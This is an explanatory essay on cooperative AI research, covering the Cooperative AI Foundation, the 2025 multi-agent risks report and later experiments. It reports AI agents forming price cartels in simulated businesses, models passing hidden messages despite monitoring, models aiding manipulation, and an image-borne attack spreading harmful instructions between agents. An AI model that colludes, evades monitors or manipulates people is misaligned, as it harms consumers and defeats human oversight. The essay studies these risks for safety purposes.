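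The skill also cancels out only if both sides have it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study using 38 games, suggests that models from different companies are becoming equally good competitors. The newest models played only one trial of each test, so the results for any single model are imprecise. Such convergence would be mildly good news for firms that negotiate through rival AI systems, but it would not help a person who negotiates with an AI system without one of their own. The nuclear record on deterrence is a single history involving a handful of states, so it is hard to know how far it applies to large numbers of fast-moving agents.

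Single cells joined into organisms, and tribes into cities and then states. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that broad cooperation tends to beat smaller groups that live off others or fight them. But this kind of success isn't the same as welfare. States have often grown by conquest, and a larger group can do more harm to outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so cooperation may have grown partly because of conflict.

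Misaligned AI is a harder case for all three arguments. If two misaligned systems learned to work together against people, both would benefit, and "joint welfare" would rise if it counted only the systems. The foundation's *Back-fire Risks* says that a misaligned system with strong abilities to influence others would be much more dangerous than one without them. It advises great care in advancing such abilities until people are confident about solving alignment. Cooperative AI therefore depends more on alignment than the "horizontal" and "vertical" picture suggests.

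The hypothesis seems plausible if the skills spread evenly among parties who can all take part in the bargaining. It is weakest in the cases that most worry AI safety researchers, where AI systems are far more capable than people or don't share human aims.

### Differential progress

The foundation's answer is *differential progress*, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than those that can easily be used for harm. *Back-fire Risks* illustrates this with cars, where the number of road deaths depends on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast engines.

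Clifton and Martin argued for this approach in *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in March 2022. They wanted the foundation to concentrate on skills that "robustly lead to improvements in social welfare" and to avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". A *dual-use* capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. They added that telling whether progress was differential required a way to define and measure it.

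The Cooperative AI Foundation now says it wants significant progress on cooperative capabilities "relative to progress on capabilities that are dual-use". It uses "cooperative capabilities" here to mean only those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. The 2020 paper used the term more broadly, including understanding and commitment despite their harmful uses. The new wording states the goal well, but it leaves open whether any skill meets the definition.

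Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates, including "cheap talk", which is communication that is non-binding and doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. An agent can stop listening if listening harms it, so a channel for cheap talk should survive only if it helps both sides. This works if the listener can tell when listening is harmful, but a person dealing with a very persuasive machine may not be able to tell.

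Another candidate is the multilateral contract, which takes effect only if all parties accept it. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, A and B agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Unlike the demand for 8, this contract is not something one player could have imposed on the other.

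Trusted mediators are a third option. Each player may hand its decision to a neutral program with a published plan, such as "cooperate if both players have delegated to me, otherwise defect".

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts and mediators on six language models in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them and then played. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average result was 0.07 with no help, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Reputation systems, which Dafoe and colleagues had also suggested, scored only 0.23 to 0.32. When the researchers simulated a population in which high-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the results with contracts and with mediators both reached about 1.

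These results are encouraging because the models cooperated without being told to be nice. But in the earlier example, C loses 6 when A and B cooperate. A contract between A and B works just as well there, and the total still falls to 0. Contracts and mediators protect the parties from each other but do not protect outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk and recommend using their research with caution. A court can protect customers by refusing to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but that protection comes from outside the contract.

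*Surrogate goals* may be a better candidate. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

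The team tried several ways of giving language models such a goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. The best overall used three prompts. With the first, the model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. With the second, it translates that threat into an ordinary one, and with the third, it responds to the translation. The third prompt leaves out the original threat, which the model might otherwise dismiss as harmless. This method and fine-tuning both reproduced the model's usual responses to threats far better than a simple instruction did, and the three-prompt method had fewer side effects.

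Unlike a vow never to give in, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so it is hard to see how anyone could use it to harm others. But its benefit is limited. Alice must believe that Bob's agent really has the goal, and the goal removes only the damage from failed threats, while extortion remains as rewarding as before.

### Measuring what agents do with their skills

Another way to separate good from bad is to measure agents' dispositions as well as their abilities. The foundation's grant guidance, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, calls dispositions "propensities". The foundation's 2025 call for proposals made capabilities and propensities its two highest priorities.

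There is some evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of the same model together for 20 rounds of a task in which they could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict cooperation, though eight is too few to rule out a modest link.

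In *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), Shah, Kartik and Karkar of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay tried to measure the difference directly. They wrote ten scenarios about local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter, and asked seven models to argue for one side, first openly and then with a request for the sharpest framing and few caveats. With the second request, scores for helping manipulation rose by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and scores for preserving opposing concerns fell by 1.67. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request to fake a consensus, but its scores shifted about as much as those of the other strong models under the subtler pressure, which a test using only blatant requests would have missed.

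A short instruction to consider everyone affected undid part of the damage. It cut GPT-5.4's manipulation score from 2.1 to 1.3, where 1 is the best possible. The study is a small pilot with invented disputes, and the main judge was itself a Claude model, but differential progress requires roughly this kind of measurement.

Tests of cooperative skill can also reward dual-use skills. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that the foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored. Twenty-five teams built agents on the same small language model, and the organisers scored them on achieving mutual gains with unfamiliar partners. Persuasion was the main ability that set the top agents apart from a simple "rational" agent. The lowest scorers were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.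 Persuasion and sanctioning help with cooperation, but a contest made mostly of opportunities for mutual gain is weak evidence of how the winners would behave when they could gain more by exploiting someone.

In one of the contest's scenarios, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. The contest organisers count joining the strike as cooperation, and most people would probably agree, but the boss might call it collusion. Structurally, it is close to firms agreeing to raise their prices. *Back-fire Risks* states that there is no "clear-cut technical distinction" between cooperation and collusion. Telling them apart requires judging whose interests count and which kinds of competition are worth protecting, which can't be done by measuring skill.

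According to the same course unit, the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". In practice, researchers in the field consider the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and the unit advises them to be cautious and consult colleagues who work on safety. Differential development is the foundation's main safeguard, but its grant guidance still asks for research on how far such development is possible at all.

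### "These skills are coming anyway"

As a newcomer to the field, Tilli also found the list of cooperative capabilities worrying, because deception, manipulation and extortion require them too. Tilli still does, but replies that these capabilities are being developed outside cooperative AI anyway. On this view, the field should study them as they emerge, encourage beneficial cooperation and suppress harmful tendencies.

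The factual part of this reply is convincing, because companies want agents that can negotiate, persuade and predict what customers will do, with or without a charity's encouragement. The models in *CoopEval* were ordinary commercial or freely available ones, and most could already design workable contracts.

As a defence of the field, though, Tilli's reply supports grants for measuring and steering dual-use skills but gives hardly any support to grants for advancing them. It applies only to skills that would be developed anyway without a long delay. A grant to build those skills adds little, and the foundation prefers to fund work that would not happen without it.

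The foundation's spending fits this only in part. Its list of grants from July 2025 includes 639,830 Swedish kronor for Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems, some of which are also essential for cooperation. It also includes £74,344 for Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models pick up goals such as spite, and how training could favour cooperative dispositions instead. Both projects are about steering. But another $150,974 went to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University to build agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of unfamiliar partners. That project will test whether exploitative strategies can defeat the agents, which is sensible, but the ability to learn a stranger's preferences quickly is also useful for fraud.

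More recently, the emphasis has moved towards Tilli's view. The foundation's $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA is for proposals to build realistic test environments and develop a science of how networks of agents behave and fail. Its stated purpose is to understand, evaluate and control risks from large numbers of interacting agents.

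## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks and its evidence

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a catalogue of the ways groups of AI agents could go wrong. The report has 44 authors, led by Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director. Seven had posts at Google DeepMind: Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo, Michael Dennis, Iason Gabriel, Sébastien Krier, Kate Larson and Georgios Piliouras. Hughes, Leibo and Larson had co-written the 2020 paper that founded the field.

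The report's long author list is weaker support for its claims than it looks. According to a note under the abstract, authorship does not mean that a person endorses every claim, or that their employer endorses any of the report. Most authors worked on particular sections, and some, including Larson, only gave guidance.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether cooperation is wanted and whether the agents' goals are identical, mixed or opposed. If cooperation is unwanted, as between rival firms setting prices, the failure is *collusion*. If cooperation is wanted and doesn't happen, the failure is *miscoordination* when the agents have the same goal and *conflict* when their goals only partly agree. When agents' goals are completely opposed, not cooperating doesn't count as a failure, because neither agent could gain without the other losing.

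Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes wars, but also the 1, 1 outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, even if there is no hostility between the players. They acknowledge that most people use the word more narrowly.

They then describe seven "risk factors", which are ways in which these failures can come about.

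| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another cannot check | The owner of a good used car can't sell it because buyers don't trust the description |
| Network effects | Small errors or changes spread and grow | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again, and its score on factual questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
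| Selection pressures | Training or the market rewards bad behaviour | Developers keep whichever agent beats its rivals, and end up with a spiteful one |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they use binding ones as threats | Two sides both commit to demanding 8 out of 10, and get nothing |
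| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Two models together produced insecure code in 43% of attempts, but each alone in under 3% |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers have more ways in, and attacks can spread between agents | One doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it gives no estimate of how likely or how severe each problem is.

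### What changed after 2020

The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues was mainly about the skills agents need to cooperate. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues concentrates on how things go wrong, and its advice is sometimes the reverse. For example, the 2020 paper treated commitment as a capability to build, despite its dangers, while the 2025 report lists "limiting commitment power" among its research directions.

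Collusion, previously listed as a downside, also became a central concern, partly because it could defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which language models passed hidden messages to each other despite being monitored.

The third change is that the field now covers cooperative dispositions as well as cooperative capabilities. One example is caring more about future rewards, which makes cooperation easier to sustain when agents meet repeatedly. Others are a dislike of unequal outcomes and reduced vengefulness, through training data that contains less of it. This brings the field much closer to alignment, because its researchers also want to shape agents' preferences, which in 2020 they left to alignment researchers. Hammond and colleagues add that it may be unrealistic to assume anyone can always adjust an agent's objectives.

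The 2025 report puts alignment itself outside its scope, and one of its headings is "Alignment is Not Enough". It argues that capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, can produce disastrous results even if their objectives are very similar. Conitzer's two suppliers, who lower each other's quality, are a small example. The report concedes that aligned agents can help less when their principals are in serious conflict.

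In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues say they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from agents' incentives, and more capable agents will be better at acting on those incentives. If this is right, research on miscoordination could soon be out of date, and funding would do more good elsewhere.

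### An ambulance, a lake and a petrol station

The report contains 13 case studies. Three are historical, seven come from earlier research, and three are new experiments that the team ran where it could find neither. One case for each type of failure gives a fair idea of how good the evidence is.

The case study on miscoordination is one of the report's new experiments. The team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and one on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model described simulated scenes of a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. The two fine-tuned models each chose an action, such as "move to right lane", and the team counted a failure if their moves blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for ordinary copies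 of GPT-3.5.

The experimenters produced this large difference by teaching the two models opposite rules and putting them on the same road, so the result mostly confirms that opposite rules clash. Real cars would presumably load the rules of the country they are in. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and note that it may not carry over to vehicles with complex sensors and continuous steering. The experiment illustrates miscoordination but does not show how common the problem would be.

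For conflict, the report uses GovSim, a set of games about shared resources that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In the fishing version, agents choose how much to catch each month and talk between choices. The game lasts 12 months but ends early if the fish stock collapses. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses this version.

A made-up example shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they leave 50, the lake refills, and each catches 120 tonnes in a year. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and each has only 20 for the year. But if one agent takes 15 in a month while the others take 10, it gains 5 tonnes and the lake refills only to 90. To restore the lake to 100,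 the group must catch 10 tonnes less the next month. If all five share that cut equally, each loses 2 tonnes, so the agent that took more is still 3 tonnes ahead.

Fifteen language models played fishing, grazing and pollution versions of a resource-sharing game, and even the best kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues present this as a test of whether AI systems can balance individual incentives against collective welfare. But according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. An agent that doesn't realise the lake will run out is short-sighted but not necessarily selfish. Such failures should become rarer as models improve, although the report classifies them as conflict, which it says may get worse.

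The evidence on collusion comes from the German petrol market, where software that learns to set prices from sales, costs and rivals' prices became widely available in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that it raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by 9% at stations with local competitors and by 28% in markets with two stations. They took these figures from a 2020 draft. The final version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), again found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

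The later estimates are larger. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the accepted version a year before it came out, in an article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They put the average rise at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where all stations adopted, compared with those where none did. For a station that made 8 cents a litre before, these rises would add 1.2 cents and about 3 cents respectively.

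Where all stations in a market had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. When rivals match a cut that quickly, the station that made it wins few customers, so it has little reason to cut. Matching cuts in this way resembles punishing a defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The study is careful but has gaps. The economists couldn't see who had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. To separate the effect of the software from other differences between stations, they used adoption by other stations of the same brand, which probably reflects decisions at head office. They also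 don't know whether competing stations used the same supplier. If they did, the supplier's program might have coordinated their prices, which is a different problem from separate programs learning to collude. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm involved. Hammond and colleagues go a little further, writing that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude.

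The petrol study is still the best of the three because real customers paid the higher prices. It is also the furthest from the "advanced AI" of the report's title, since pricing software in 2017 could not hold a conversation or plan a business.

### Newer models in social dilemmas

The language models in the 2025 case studies are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Later experiments roughly test the prediction that conflict gets worse as capability rises, but none is conclusive.

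The models in *CoopEval* did well with contracts and mediators. Tewolde and colleagues found that in one-shot games without such help, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, the more cooperative models died out and payoffs fell across the population.

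This is weaker evidence for the prediction than it looks, because the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right way to follow that instruction, so the newer models may simply understand the game better. The result is still worrying if companies give their agents similar instructions, which seems likely.

Some of the other failures are harder to attribute to obedience. When the same partners met repeatedly, average cooperation reached 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much lower when partners changed every round and each player could see the other's record. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with those that had no record, although a reputation is supposed to reward cooperation. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also regularly failed to pick the stag in Stag Hunt, where trust would have made both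 players better off. So at least some fairly recent models still had trouble with problems that are close to pure coordination.

Better reasoning can also leave a group worse off. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models punished and contributed less often, so both the individuals and the group earned less.

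The Concordia contest, held in 2024 and written up in December 2025, tested a wider range of situations. Smith and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for the worst possible result in a scenario to 1 for the best, and the average was 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. An average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

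These low scores are weak evidence about today's best agents. All the teams used Gemma 2, a model that has only 9 billion parameters and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest had only 14 test scenarios, all in text. It is more valuable as a method, since it tests agents with partners and situations their designers have not seen, and others could repeat it with stronger models.

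### Language models as price-fixers

The evidence on collusion has grown faster. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who asked whether pricing agents built on language models would reach prices above the competitive level if nobody told them to collude. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), such agents collude in experiments under a variety of instructions, and may reach collusion faster than older learning programs.

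The second paper itself argues that this collusion is fragile when the agents differ. One important difference is patience, because a single impatient seller is enough to break a two-firm cartel. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. A player who values each round at 90% of the one before counts those later losses as 18 and keeps cooperating. A player who values each round at 40% of the one before counts them as about 1.3 and defects.

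How reassuring this is depends on how much real agents will differ. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because the best models are expensive to train. Firms could still give the same model different instructions and data. Nobody can settle this question from real sales yet, because companies have only recently started letting language models set prices.

More vivid examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run simulated businesses. The research group Epoch AI describes the basic test in *Vending-Bench 2*: a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, which includes handling stock, setting prices and haggling with suppliers. In another version, several models compete. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier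 models. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later test in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Cartels of AI agents, like human ones, can also fall apart when a member breaks the agreement. In August 2026, three other models competed for customers on a simulated street in San Francisco and could email one another under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

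These short company write-ups show that recent models can propose a cartel in plain language, which the German petrol software could not. But they cover a few simulated runs in which the models' task was to make as much money as possible, so they do not show what an agent would do for a firm that told it to obey competition law.

They also complicate the prediction that collusion grows with capability. Fable 5 colluded more readily than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 colluded less than the models before it. Andon Labs describes that improvement as better alignment, and Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessors. Developers seem able to reduce collusion by changing how they train a single model, at some cost in profit. This makes collusion look more like an alignment problem than the report's division of labour suggests. But a firm that uses a well-behaved agent may then lose to one that doesn't,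 and training one model at a time won't solve that.

### Uptake and what the report leaves out

Other researchers have started to use the report. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, cites it for the claim that systems of many agents bring new safety risks, and presents the benchmark as progress on the research the report recommends under "conflict". The people behind this work overlap with those behind the report. Conitzer co-wrote *CoopEval* and advised on the report, and Leibo co-wrote both the report and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). That paper takes up the same worry that competent agents serving their own principals can produce poor results for everyone.

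According to the foundation's announcement of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged. That was a fair warning in early 2025, and it means the report is mostly a forecast with illustrations. It would be too much to demand field data on agents that hardly anyone had deployed, but the report also doesn't rank its seven risk factors, and it is reasonable to ask for some idea of which matter most.

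The report's other large omission is deliberate. Hammond and colleagues write that they "almost entirely neglect the potential upsides" of systems with many agents. They mention upsides such as help with cooperation, greater robustness, new approaches to alignment and a wider spread of AI's benefits. A catalogue of risks can reasonably leave these out, but readers then can't use it to decide whether a world with many AI agents would be better or worse than the alternatives.

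The case studies include few comparisons with people, though more would help. One exception is the case study on simulated military crises, which cites evidence that language models often respond more aggressively than humans do. The shared lake case study gives no human score, so a reader can't tell whether a group of people would have kept the fish alive more than 54% of the time.
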